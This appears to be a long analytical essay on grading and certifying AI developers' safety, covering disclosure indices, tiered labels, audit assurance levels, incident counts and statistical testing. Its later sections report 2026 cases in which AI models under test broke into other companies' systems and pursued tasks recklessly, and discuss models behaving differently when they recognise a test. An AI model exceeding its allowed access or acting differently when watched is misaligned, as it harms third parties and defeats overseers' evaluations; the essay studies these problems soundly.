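Differences in disclosure alone can produce a large gap in scores. Suppose two developers take the same 24 of the 30 precautions that Wang and colleagues looked for. If one publishes evidence for 20 of them and the other for 10, they score 67% and 33%. The study comes closest to measuring disclosure, because undisclosed precautions earn no credit.

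Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. The Paris Call could help, because its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But Google, Meta, xAI and Z.ai didn't sign, and Stanciuc notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk.

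The AI Safety Index also tries to judge practice, mostly from the same kind of public evidence. Its grades for current harms depend least on what companies say about themselves, because they draw on outside benchmarks that test how models respond to harmful requests and other problems. In this category, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (both C-) rank above Meta (D-), although Meta is well ahead of both overall. These grades are incomplete too, and one of the experts called the category "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

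A newer tracker also tests the models themselves. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that leading models behave very differently when they act as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, do worst. Such tests can reveal differences between products that signatures and frameworks would not show.

A developer with better safety practices can still pose more risk, because risk also depends on what its model can do. Suppose a very capable model would have a 20% chance of causing a serious incident each year without safeguards, and its developer's safeguards prevent nine in ten of those incidents, which leaves a 2% chance. A less capable model might have a 2% chance without safeguards, and a careless developer might prevent only half of the incidents, which leaves 1%. The careful developer would deserve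 the better grade, but its model would be twice as likely to cause a serious incident.

This could matter for the companies at the top of the Index. Anthropic came first, and the same report says its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. DeepSeek came second to last, but had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to cover. The grades are not adjusted for this difference in capability.

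Neither Wang and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute tested whether higher scores go with less harm. For cars, researchers compared star ratings with deaths and injuries on the road and found that the ratings predicted real differences. Reported safety incidents are only one of the 37 indicators behind the Index's grades, but if companies with poor grades turned out to have had more past incidents, that would be partly because those incidents had lowered their grades. A fair test would have to use incidents that happened after the experts gave their grades.

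## Grades, tiers and published scores

Suppose kitchen scores are spread evenly from 70 to 100, and the town inspector keeps the ordinary sticker for kitchens that score between 70 and 90 but adds a gold one for those above 90. Diners used to expect a score of 85 from every kitchen with a sticker. They now expect 95 from a kitchen with a gold sticker and 80 from one with an ordinary sticker, which cuts the mean squared error of their estimates from 75 to 25.

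However, kitchens just below the new line lose out. Diners used to assume that a kitchen scoring 89 was an 85, and now they assume it is an 80, although it is as clean as before. They now judge every kitchen scoring between about 83 and 90 less accurately. A kitchen scoring 91 is only two points better than one scoring 89, but its sticker makes it look 15 points better, so the owner of the kitchen at 89 has a strong reason to raise the score by two points.

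An extra tier can also reduce effort. In the earlier example of three developers, the certificate showed only whether a developer had reached a safety level of 2.0. The weakest developer gave up, and the other two reached that level. If the certifier adds a lower tier at 1.2, the weakest developer rises to it, but the other two drop to it because it leaves them with more money after costs.

| What the certificate shows | Weakest | Middle | Strongest | Mean safety |
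|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, at 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Tiers at 1.2 and 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| Tiers at 1.2 and 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.33 |
| Minimum of 1.2, exact levels above it | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.27 |

An upper tier at 1.6 is just low enough that the strongest developer still chooses to meet it. It leads that developer to be safer than exact scores would, because stopping at 1.5 earns no more credit than stopping at 1.2. But to put the tiers in the right places, the certifier has to know roughly what safety costs each developer, knowledge that exact scores above a minimum don't require.

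### A new tier on an online marketplace

Sellers in a real market have reacted in both of these ways. *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* (Hui, Liu and Zhang, 2023) studied a field experiment on a large e-commerce site that already certified its best sellers. The site added a tier that was easier to reach and depended less on a seller's past record.

Good sellers who had joined recently gained the most. Demand for their products rose, they had more reason to provide good quality, and they became more likely to reach the top tier later. Similarly, Elfenbein and colleagues found that eBay's badge helped sellers with short records more. But some established sellers, for whom good service was expensive, reduced their effort and moved from the top tier to the new one. According to *From High Bar to Uneven Bars*, the net effect on effort depends on how heavily a market's requirements rely on past performance.

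An AI certificate that required three years without a serious incident would shut out a new developer, however careful. A lower tier would give that developer a way to prove itself, but it would also let an established developer drop to it. With only six established developers, one doing so would matter more than it would among thousands of online sellers.

### When a finer label leads to worse choices

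More tiers can give buyers better information and still leave some of them worse off. Ansink and Klapwijk (2026) illustrate this in *Tier count in traffic-light eco-labels* with two products that score 0.18 and 0.22 for environmental quality, where the greener one costs slightly more. A two-tier label puts both in the same tier, so the buyer takes the cheaper one. A third tier that starts at 0.20 separates them.

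Suppose the buyer would pay $10 for a full point of environmental quality and the greener product costs $1 more. The true difference, 0.04, is worth 40 cents to her. But if products in the lower tier average 0.10 and those in the next tier average 0.35, she infers from the label a difference of 0.25, worth $2.50. She pays the extra dollar and loses 60 cents.

Adding a tier harms buyers as a group only if those who switch products because of it are worse off on average, and Ansink and Klapwijk don't claim that this usually happens. Harm is more likely if firms aim for the new threshold, because many products then fall just above or just below it, and less likely if firms make real improvements to reach a higher tier.

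To test part of this account, the researchers asked 619 Americans to choose between rolls of trash bags that differed in price, thickness and an "enviro-score". Half saw red or green labels, and the others saw red, yellow or green ones. Compared with a red label, a green one raised the chance of choosing a roll by about 6 percentage points with two colours and about 21 points with three, although green meant only "the top tier" in both versions. People who saw three colours also relied less on price to judge how environmentally friendly a roll was. When two rolls differed only in price, 28% of them thought one was better for the environment, compared with 43% of those who saw two colours.

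The choices were hypothetical, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone ended up worse off. But it suggests that the number of tiers changes how people interpret the top one. A hospital comparing developers with yearly risks of 2.9% and 3.1% could make the same mistake as the trash-bag buyer if the boundary between two grades were 3%.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within weeks the county voted to make restaurants display a card with a letter grade from their latest inspection. Inspectors had been visiting for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the result.

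*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned 5% more revenue than those with a B. The higher scores could have meant only that inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness. These fell by 20%, which suggested that the kitchens really were cleaner.

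The study became a standard argument for simple public grades, and nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grading. But grades elsewhere worked less well. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, concentrating on San Diego and New York. It found grade inflation in San Diego, while inspectors in New York differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

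Ho then tried to build on the Los Angeles result while designing a trial of restaurant grading for Seattle. He and his colleagues noticed that food-related hospital admissions vary so much from year to year that even a 20% drop would be hard to detect. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 to see why Los Angeles had been different.

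The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state a few years before Los Angeles introduced grade cards. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which had no such peak. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other southern counties, they found almost the same apparent benefit, although none of those counties had changed its grading.

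In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding of a decline in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They agreed that the decline was large only relative to central and northern California, and was statistically insignificant relative to the rest of southern California.

The illness result is therefore too weak to show whether grades prevent disease. Ho and colleagues point out in an earlier version of the paper that a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, so a sound study could easily miss a substantial benefit. They didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, which still stand, so customers seem to have cared about the grades and restaurants to have responded. Serious AI incidents are much rarer than food poisoning, so a similar study of graded developers would be even harder.

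American nursing homes receive up to five stars, and the rating has combined inspectors' findings with information that the homes supply about their own staffing and residents. A home can therefore look safer by leaving a resident's fall out of its records. Suppose the rating were a plain average of an inspector's score of 50 and two self-reported scores of 80, which is 70. By adding ten points to each of its own scores, the home could raise its rating to almost 77 with no change in the inspector's score. Much of the evidence about AI developers comes from their own tests, so a published grade would need to separate what the auditor measured from what the developer reported.

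### A simple label beside an exact figure

A certifier could publish both a pass and a score and let customers use whichever they prefer. American refrigerators already carry both, with the Energy Star as the pass and a compulsory label showing estimated running costs as the score. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, used sales records from a large retailer to estimate how many buyers relied on each.

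He used a rule change in April 2008 that removed the star from about half of the models on sale. Shops kept selling many of them, so he could compare sales of the same refrigerator with and without the star. Electricity prices also vary, which makes the same refrigerator cheaper to run in some counties than in others. Buyers who respond to running costs should notice that difference, unlike those who look only at the star.

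| Household income | Relied on running costs | Relied on the star | Relied on neither | Value star users put on the star itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The last column shows what star users would pay beyond the expected energy savings. In 2008, the average certified refrigerator used 68 fewer kilowatt-hours a year than the average uncertified one, a saving of only about $8. Star users may have enjoyed owning a certified product or mistaken the star for a sign of general quality.

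Houde then estimated that removing the star, with products and prices unchanged, would leave buyers between $5 and $12 better off each. Most of this gain depends on treating the extra value buyers place on the star as a mistake, which is debatable. Without that assumption, they would still gain between $1 and $3, because some who rely on the star alone would otherwise have read the running costs. These are tiny sums for a refrigerator, and the estimate leaves out any effect of the star on what manufacturers build.

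Houde suggests replacing the star with letter grades, as in Europe. He also cites a Swiss study of cars graded from A to G, in which only A-rated cars sold for more, so buyers may not use the whole scale.

A simple warning may work better than a simple reward. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that displaying hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring San Francisco restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get another. An AI certifier could publish everyone's scores and add a plain warning to the poor ones. A hospital with its own specialists would probably read the scores, and a small clinic would at least see the warning.

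### Absolute and relative grades

An absolute grade compares a developer with a fixed standard, while a relative grade, such as a rank, compares it with other developers. A teacher's grades are absolute if she gives an A to everyone who scores over 80, and relative if she gives an A to the top fifth of the class.

A hospital could use a ranking of the six developers to choose between them, but not to judge whether any of them is safe enough. In the running example, their yearly risks of a serious incident range from 0.5% to 8%. If every risk were five times as high, the range would be 2.5% to 40%, but the ranking would be the same. It would also be the same if every risk were a tenth as high. The AI Safety Index uses letter grades, which show that even the best company did badly on preparing for extreme risks, while a ranking would have hidden this.

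Absolute grades have a different problem, which *Informative Grading Requires Cross-Course Comparability* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) analyses for universities. A student's mark depends on both her ability and the difficulty of the course. Suppose the mark equals ability minus difficulty, and every course gives an A for 63 or more. A student with an ability of 80 gets 60 in a course with a difficulty of 20 and misses the A, while a student with an ability of 70 gets 65 in a course with a difficulty of 5 and receives one. Gans and Kominers prove that when courses vary enough, no common marking scale can guarantee that the student with the higher grade is at least as able, unless it gives everyone the same grade.

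AI audits, like students' courses, could differ in difficulty, so a developer that scores 80 with a demanding auditor may be safer than one that scores 90 with an easier one. When students are assigned to courses at random, a higher grade still indicates higher ability on average, under some further conditions. That can fail when students choose their own courses and the ambitious students choose harder ones. Assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would therefore make grades easier to compare as well as making auditors more honest.

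A full record of grades can also show how hard each course is, if enough students take the same ones. Similarly, suppose one auditor gives Developer A 80 and Developer B 70, while another gives Developer B 85 and Developer C 90. The scores for Developer B suggest that the second auditor is 15 points more generous, so the first would probably have given Developer C about 75. This assumes that each auditor is equally generous to every developer, and one shared developer is weak evidence of that. With six developers, though, it would be practical for two auditors to assess each one.

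Gans and Kominers wrote during a debate at Harvard over whether to cap the share of A grades in each course. A cap stops inflation, but it makes the meaning of an A depend on who else took the course. If only two of the six AI developers could get an A, the third safest would get a B even if all six were excellent. Gans and Kominers prefer to put pressure on a course's average grade without restricting the spread of grades. Even that would be awkward for an auditor with only two clients, since a high average might just mean both were safe.

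### Four levels of assurance

None of these grades shows how far to trust the audit behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The last column gives their January 2026 view of when each level would be feasible. The 2027 dates depended on large investments beginning soon.

| Level | Time and access | What it can miss | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
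| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests on one system and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records and interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; clever fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
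| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and surprise inspections | Tricks unknown even to well-funded experts | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities but take most of what the developer tells them on trust. Their conclusions apply to one system and go out of date quickly. In some industries, this wouldn't count as an audit. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks would catch a developer that reported only its most favourable results, or one with careless safety practices.

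At AAL-3, auditors can examine any part of the company, and someone other than the developer must pay them. AAL-4 applies when the auditor must assume that the developer is actively trying to cheat. Several teams would work independently, and the company's chips would be tested for tampering. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between countries such as the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word. They recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the leading edge.

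A higher level means a more trustworthy audit, not a safer developer. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are terrible. Customers could easily misread the numbers, because on most scales a 3 is better than a 1. A developer might also advertise its AAL-3 audit without mentioning the result.

When developers choose their own assurance level, it can still be indirect evidence of safety, because a company with something to hide has more reason to refuse a deep audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason. If the law required AAL-3 of everyone, the level would no longer provide this evidence, but the findings would be more reliable for every developer.

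### A report that states both

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to give its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A customer needs more than the conclusion, as an invented summary for two developers shows. Both developers must keep the share of attacks that get past their safeguards at or below 6%.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass | Pass |
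| Attacks that got past the safeguards | 10 of 500 (2%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) |
| Likely range, allowing for chance | 1% to 4% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| Assurance level | AAL-1 | AAL-3 |
| Scope | One released model | All models, including internal ones |
| What the auditor can't rule out | Customers may be using a different version; the company may have hidden problems | Very sophisticated deception |
| Faults found and repaired | None | Three |
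| When the result lapses | When the model or its safeguards change | When any model or safeguard in the scope changes |

Developer A did better in its test, but the hospital has more reason to rely on Developer B's result. The likely range for Developer A allows only for luck in the 500 attacks, not for the possibility that the auditor tested the wrong version of the model. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 30% chance of a failure like that, and that the true figure would then be 12%. Its best estimate for Developer A is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12%, or 5%, the same as for Developer B. A hospital that trusted short audits more than this would choose Developer A, and one that trusted them less would choose Developer B. If each developer had only a plain pass, the hospital couldn't make this comparison.

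The last row matters more for AI than for refrigerators because developers change their models so often that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on no longer hold.

### Objections to publishing more

Published figures can look more exact than they are. Suppose a third developer let through 12 attacks out of 500, compared with Developer A's 10. A newspaper could rank Developer A higher, but two equally safe developers would differ by at least that much by chance about three times in four. New York's restaurant grades had the same weakness, because much of the difference between two restaurants could come from the inspectors.

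Reporting only a pass doesn't remove the uncertainty, however. A developer whose true rate is 6.5% should fail the 6% test, but with 500 attacks it would pass by luck more than a third of the time. A customer who sees only the pass can't tell that the result was close. Publishing the likely range along with the score answers the objection better than hiding the score, and a certifier could refuse to rank developers whose ranges overlap.

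Security is a stronger reason for withholding information. A report that described exactly how an attack got past a developer's safeguards would help other attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The public version could usually include the share of attacks that succeeded, since that doesn't reveal how to carry one out, but even a bare score might direct attackers to the weakest developer. The certifier could give a developer a short, fixed time to repair a serious fault before publishing, as long as the report still mentioned the fault.

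If an AI auditor keeps its test entirely secret, outsiders can't judge the test. As a compromise, the auditor could publish the kinds of attack it tried and how many of each, keep the exact wording of the attacks secret, and let a second auditor see everything.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers will work on whatever earns points. If the score covers cyberattacks but not what a model does when it works unsupervised, a developer can improve its grade by moving engineers from the second problem to the first, which might also raise its total risk. Exact scores give every developer this incentive, whereas a plain pass gives it only to those near the bar.

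Certifiers can choose measures that are harder to exploit, but those being certified may then have less reason to try. *Designing Quality Certificates* describes eBay's choice between buyers' reports and its own records of what sellers did. Buyers' reports are closer to what customers care about, but sellers can't fully control them and may stop trying. Sellers have more control over what goes into the records, so they have more reason to work on what the records measure, even where it matters less to buyers. For AI, a count of real incidents would be like the buyers' reports, and a checklist of safety procedures would be like the records.

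Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and run the tests where the developer can't watch, so that it can't train its model to pass them. An auditor could also keep the subject of its deepest tests secret until the audit begins. If the auditor picked one of four kinds of risk at random each year, a developer that neglected one of them would have a one-in-four chance of being caught that year. The auditor would have to test all six developers on the same subject to keep their scores comparable. A developer could still neglect any risk not on the list without being caught.

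## Incident records, test measurements and insurance prices

An auditor can score developers on inputs, such as the money and staff time they put into safety, or on outputs, meaning how safe the product turns out to be. ISO 9001 certifies inputs, as most of the planned AI audits would, and Energy Star certifies outputs. Camboni and Carnehl (2025), in *Inputs or Outputs*, ask which of the two a certifier should test to get as much output as possible.

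Customers in the model care only about outputs, so testing outputs seems the obvious choice. The trouble is that able firms can coast. Suppose safety equals effort multiplied by ability, and effort costs

effort² / 2

One developer has an ability of 1 and the other 1.5. Customers pay each certificate holder an amount equal to the average safety they expect from holders, and pay nothing to a developer without a certificate. If the certificate requires a safety level of 2, the weaker developer needs an effort of 2, which costs everything it earns. The stronger one needs an effort of only 1.33 and stops there, although extra effort from it would add more safety than the same effort from its rival.

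Testing inputs prevents this. If the certificate requires an effort of 2.5, regardless of the resulting safety, the two developers reach safety levels of 2.5 and 3.75. Customers pay the average, 3.125, which just covers the cost. But this works only if customers expect both developers to pass. If they suspect that only the weaker one would pass, they offer 2.5. Neither developer applies at that price, so customers never find out they were wrong, and nobody makes any effort. A lower requirement of 2 would avoid this collapse, because even the most pessimistic customers would pay enough to cover the cost.

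Under Camboni and Carnehl's solution, a firm passes if its output reaches a high bar, or if its output reaches a lower bar and it also makes a required effort. In the example, the high bar could be 3.2, and the lower bar and the required effort could both be 2.3. Customers then know that any holder has a safety level of at least 2.3. The stronger developer can reach 3.2 at a cost of 2.28, so it applies even if customers expect the worst. When both developers pass, the price is 2.75, which covers the weaker one's cost of 2.65.

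| What the certificate requires | Effort (weaker, stronger) | Safety (weaker, stronger) | Mean safety | Could effort collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of 2 | 2, 1.33 | 2, 2 | 2.00 | No |
| Effort of 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 3.75 | 3.13 | Yes |
| Effort of 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 2.50 | No |
| Safety of 3.2, or safety and effort of 2.3 | 2.3, 2.13 | 2.3, 3.2 | 2.75 | No |

(A developer that would just break even is assumed to apply.)

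Camboni and Carnehl prove that a certifier worried about collapse does best with a pass/fail test of this kind. Allowing more grades doesn't remove the need to combine inputs and outputs. The combined test increases safety, but customers learn less from the certificate. Everyone knows that both holders are at 2 under the plain safety test, whereas the combined test gives the same certificate to one developer at 2.3 and another at 3.2.

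The model assumes that firms can hide effort but not fake it. This is optimistic, since some plants earned an ISO 14001 certificate without putting their written procedures into practice. The model also assumes that the certifier can measure outputs exactly, but the most important output for a frontier developer is a low chance of a disaster, which nobody can measure directly.

Suppose the certificate required a year without a serious incident. In the running example of six developers, one with a yearly risk of 8% would pass 92% of the time, and one with a risk of 0.5% would pass 99.5%. If the certificate were worth $100 million, a developer that cut its risk from 8% to 0.5% would gain only $7.5 million a year on average.

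### How long a clean record takes to show anything

A developer with no serious incident in n years could still be quite risky. The usual way to put a limit on the risk is to find the yearly risk p at which a record that clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n years without an incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on a developer's yearly risk is about 3/n if n is large. The limit is about 26% after ten clean years and 3% after a hundred, and a developer would need about 300 to show that its yearly risk was below 1%. Pooling the six developers' records would be faster, since ten clean years for all of them make 60 developer-years. But that would put an upper limit of about 5% on their average yearly risk without showing how their risks differ.

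Telling two developers apart takes just as long. Suppose a hospital starts with even odds that a supplier's yearly risk of an incident is 1% rather than 4%, and wants to reach odds of 20 to 1. Each year without an incident multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03, so the hospital needs around 97 such years. A single incident would divide the odds by four, cancelling 45 of those years. Even a developer whose risk was 1% would have only a 38% chance of going 97 years without an incident. These figures also assume that the risk stays the same from one model to the next.

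### Counting near misses

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, are more common and so give an answer sooner. Suppose a safer developer has two a year on average and a riskier one has six, at steady rates and independently of each other. After t years and k near misses, the odds in favour of the lower rate have changed by a factor of

e^(4t) / 3^k

A year with two near misses multiplies by 6 the odds that a developer's true rate is two a year rather than six. Two such years multiply the odds by 37. If the true rate is two, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of two takes about 1.7 years on average. If the true rate is six, reaching 20 to 1 in favor of six takes less time.

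A count of near misses is useful only if near misses lead to serious incidents at a similar rate at each developer. If one in 200 becomes a serious incident, a developer with two near misses a year has a yearly risk of about 1%, and a developer with six has a risk of about 3%. But the second developer might have better safeguards that stop all but one in 600, and then its yearly risk would also be about 1%.

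How much a developer does matters too. A company that runs three times as many tests, or has three times as many customers, should expect about three times as many near misses from equally safe models. What the public sees also depends on how hard each company looks and how much it admits:

reported near misses = actual near misses × share found × share disclosed

Suppose Developer A has six near misses, finds 90% of them and reports every one it finds, while Developer B has 20, finds 30% and reports half of those. The public sees about five from A and three from B, so B looks safer even though it had more than three times as many near misses.

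### What the 2026 incidents show

The summer's disclosures that AI models had entered other organisations' systems during tests have all of these problems. The incidents were also borderline near misses, because some of the models did limited damage. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traced Meta's case, like Anthropic's, to a configuration error that left the test connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's model reached the internet on its own by exploiting an unknown flaw.

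Anthropic searched its records only because of OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found it in August, when they came across more records with internet access while gathering material to share with the evaluator METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven test runs, or about one in 69 million of the records in the wider search. The first search had found six in 141,006, or one in 23,500. Because these two rates come from the same company and almost the same events, a comparison between companies would need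 a shared definition of which records to count.

Google's cases took longer to become public. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that a Google model entered three companies' systems in May, and that Google confirmed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal had learned of it. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test, says it notified the developers involved in late July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) adds that Google hadn't thought public disclosure necessary.

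| Incidents made public by | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 August | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 September | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 September | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For about six weeks after Meta's announcement, this count would have ranked Google first among the three companies. The last two changes in the table reflect what people learned about events in January and May, not what the models had recently done.

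The table also depends on what counts as an incident. It leaves out one that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that incident separately because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Public databases, on the other hand, may list the same event twice. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an international economic organisation, has two entries that appear to describe the same event at Meta. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes it as harm to property, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred.

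Sorting the incidents by cause would not help much either, because a developer's view of the cause can change. In July, Anthropic thought its three cases were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models were misaligned. They had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A count of "misalignment incidents" would have gone from none to three without any new event. Google drew the same distinction. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), a summary of press reports, reports that Google stayed quiet because it didn't consider the episode misalignment.

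The cases also aren't independent evidence about each company. Irregular was involved in the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and it told Sabin that the same security issues caused Google's incidents and those at other developers. A developer that had never hired Irregular could have had equally reckless models without having an incident.

The models' behaviour is slightly more informative than the count. Google says its model stopped each time. One of Anthropic's models also stopped once it recognised that its target was real, while another continued. But when Anthropic reran the model that had stopped, starting from points in the original record, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck. Google's three stops would need the same check before anyone credited the company for them.

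So the 2026 counts don't show which of the three developers is the riskiest. They are evidence against any claim that all three had this danger under control, and Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe.

Better incident counts would need one definition, one search method and a searcher other than the developer. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a step towards outside searches, although some critics think such access makes evaluators less independent. METR's investigation of the four incidents also covers records from outside the periods when they happened. METR (2026) says an initial scan of its own records found no evidence that AI agents had broken into anyone's systems during its tests, and it has published accounts of two attacks on its own systems that it considered near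 misses.

A certifier that penalised reported near misses would give developers a reason not to look for them. Suppose each report costs a developer $10 million in lost sales, and concealing a near miss costs $50 million if it comes out. Concealing it then costs less on average if the chance of exposure is below 20%. The certifier could raise that chance by running its own searches, or it could penalise developers only for reporting late or failing to search.

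### Testing against a stated failure rate

A certifier doesn't have to wait for events if it can produce them in a test. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate modelled on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Their objection to current AI rules is that none of them states an acceptable failure rate or a way to check it. The scheme has five steps:

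1. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions that the test will cover.
2. A tester takes inputs that the system handles correctly, such as photographs of pedestrians, and makes many small random changes to each.
3. For every altered input, the tester records how confident the system was in the most tempting wrong answer.
4. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester calculates how often the wrong answer would win, including cases too rare to appear in the sample.
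5. The tester averages the results, adds a margin for sampling error, and passes the system if the total is within the limit.

Anyone can repeat the test without seeing inside the system, and the certificate would state a risk in numbers. It would clearly show the minimum standard that every holder had met. If the tester published the measured rates as well as the pass, readers could also compare the holders.

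The difficulty is the number of tests required. If a tester only counts failures and finds none in n tests, the limit is 3/n, as it is for n clean years. Levy and Perl set the margin in the fifth step with Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious formula for how far a sample average can be from the true average. This formula needs far more tests to reach the same limit.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed under Hoeffding's inequality |
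|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion billion |

At a million tests a second, the last figure would take more than 47,000 years. A limit of one in a hundred or one in a thousand is practical and could still reveal large differences between developers. This method can't meet the aviation standard, as Levy and Perl partly concede when they call the formula notoriously conservative.

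The bell curve in the fourth step is also a problem, because the scores often don't follow one when testers make random typing errors in text for a language model. The formal guarantee is then lost. Levy and Perl point out that in one check the method's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. That would be accurate enough for a limit of one in a hundred, but more than a million times too coarse for one in a billion.

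Random sampling can also miss a narrow but catastrophic fault, and the certificate doesn't cover conditions outside the stated range or deliberate attacks. The exclusion of attacks is an especially large gap for frontier AI. If one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users will almost never send such a request, but an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. The paper's example, an automatic braking system, is a proof of concept, not a certification of a real product.

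### Hours needed to defeat safeguards

For deliberate attacks, testers can instead measure how long skilled people take to get past a developer's safeguards, as government testers do. Unlike a pass/fail test, this measure can distinguish between developers even when all their safeguards eventually fail. If experts need 5 hours with one model and 50 with another, the second is harder to misuse, at least for people with similar skills.

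The times vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Suppose five teams take 20 hours on average, and their times vary as much as the gaps between random events. The true average could be from about 10 to 62 hours, so a rival whose average was 35 hours might be no better. Testers also have to stop at some point. If they give up on three developers after 40 hours, all three get "more than 40", which distinguishes them no better than a pass would.

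The hours an expert needed to get past a model's safeguards last spring could badly overstate its protection today, because once an attack becomes public, the next person may need only minutes to copy it. The measure also covers only misuse, so a model that breaks into other companies' systems without anyone asking it to could score very well.

### Models that behave differently in tests

More testing reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. Suppose Model A recognises nine in ten tests. It fails on 1% of those, and on 10% of real tasks and unrecognised tests. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1.9%, and running ten times as many tests will only make that estimate more precise. If Model B fails on 4% of tasks whether or not it is being tested, Model A will get the better score but fail 2.5 times as often in use.

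Tests can also overstate the risk, since a model may be more reckless if it believes nothing is real. Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the original incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the setting was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, so a model's statement that it is in a test is weak evidence of how it would act outside one.

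Test results are also less reliable when a developer has seen the questions and trained its model on them. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in August in which outside bodies, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, tested one of its smaller models on questions that encryption kept hidden from Google. This prevents the developer from preparing for the exact test, but the model may still notice that it is being tested.

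### What an insurance premium could reveal

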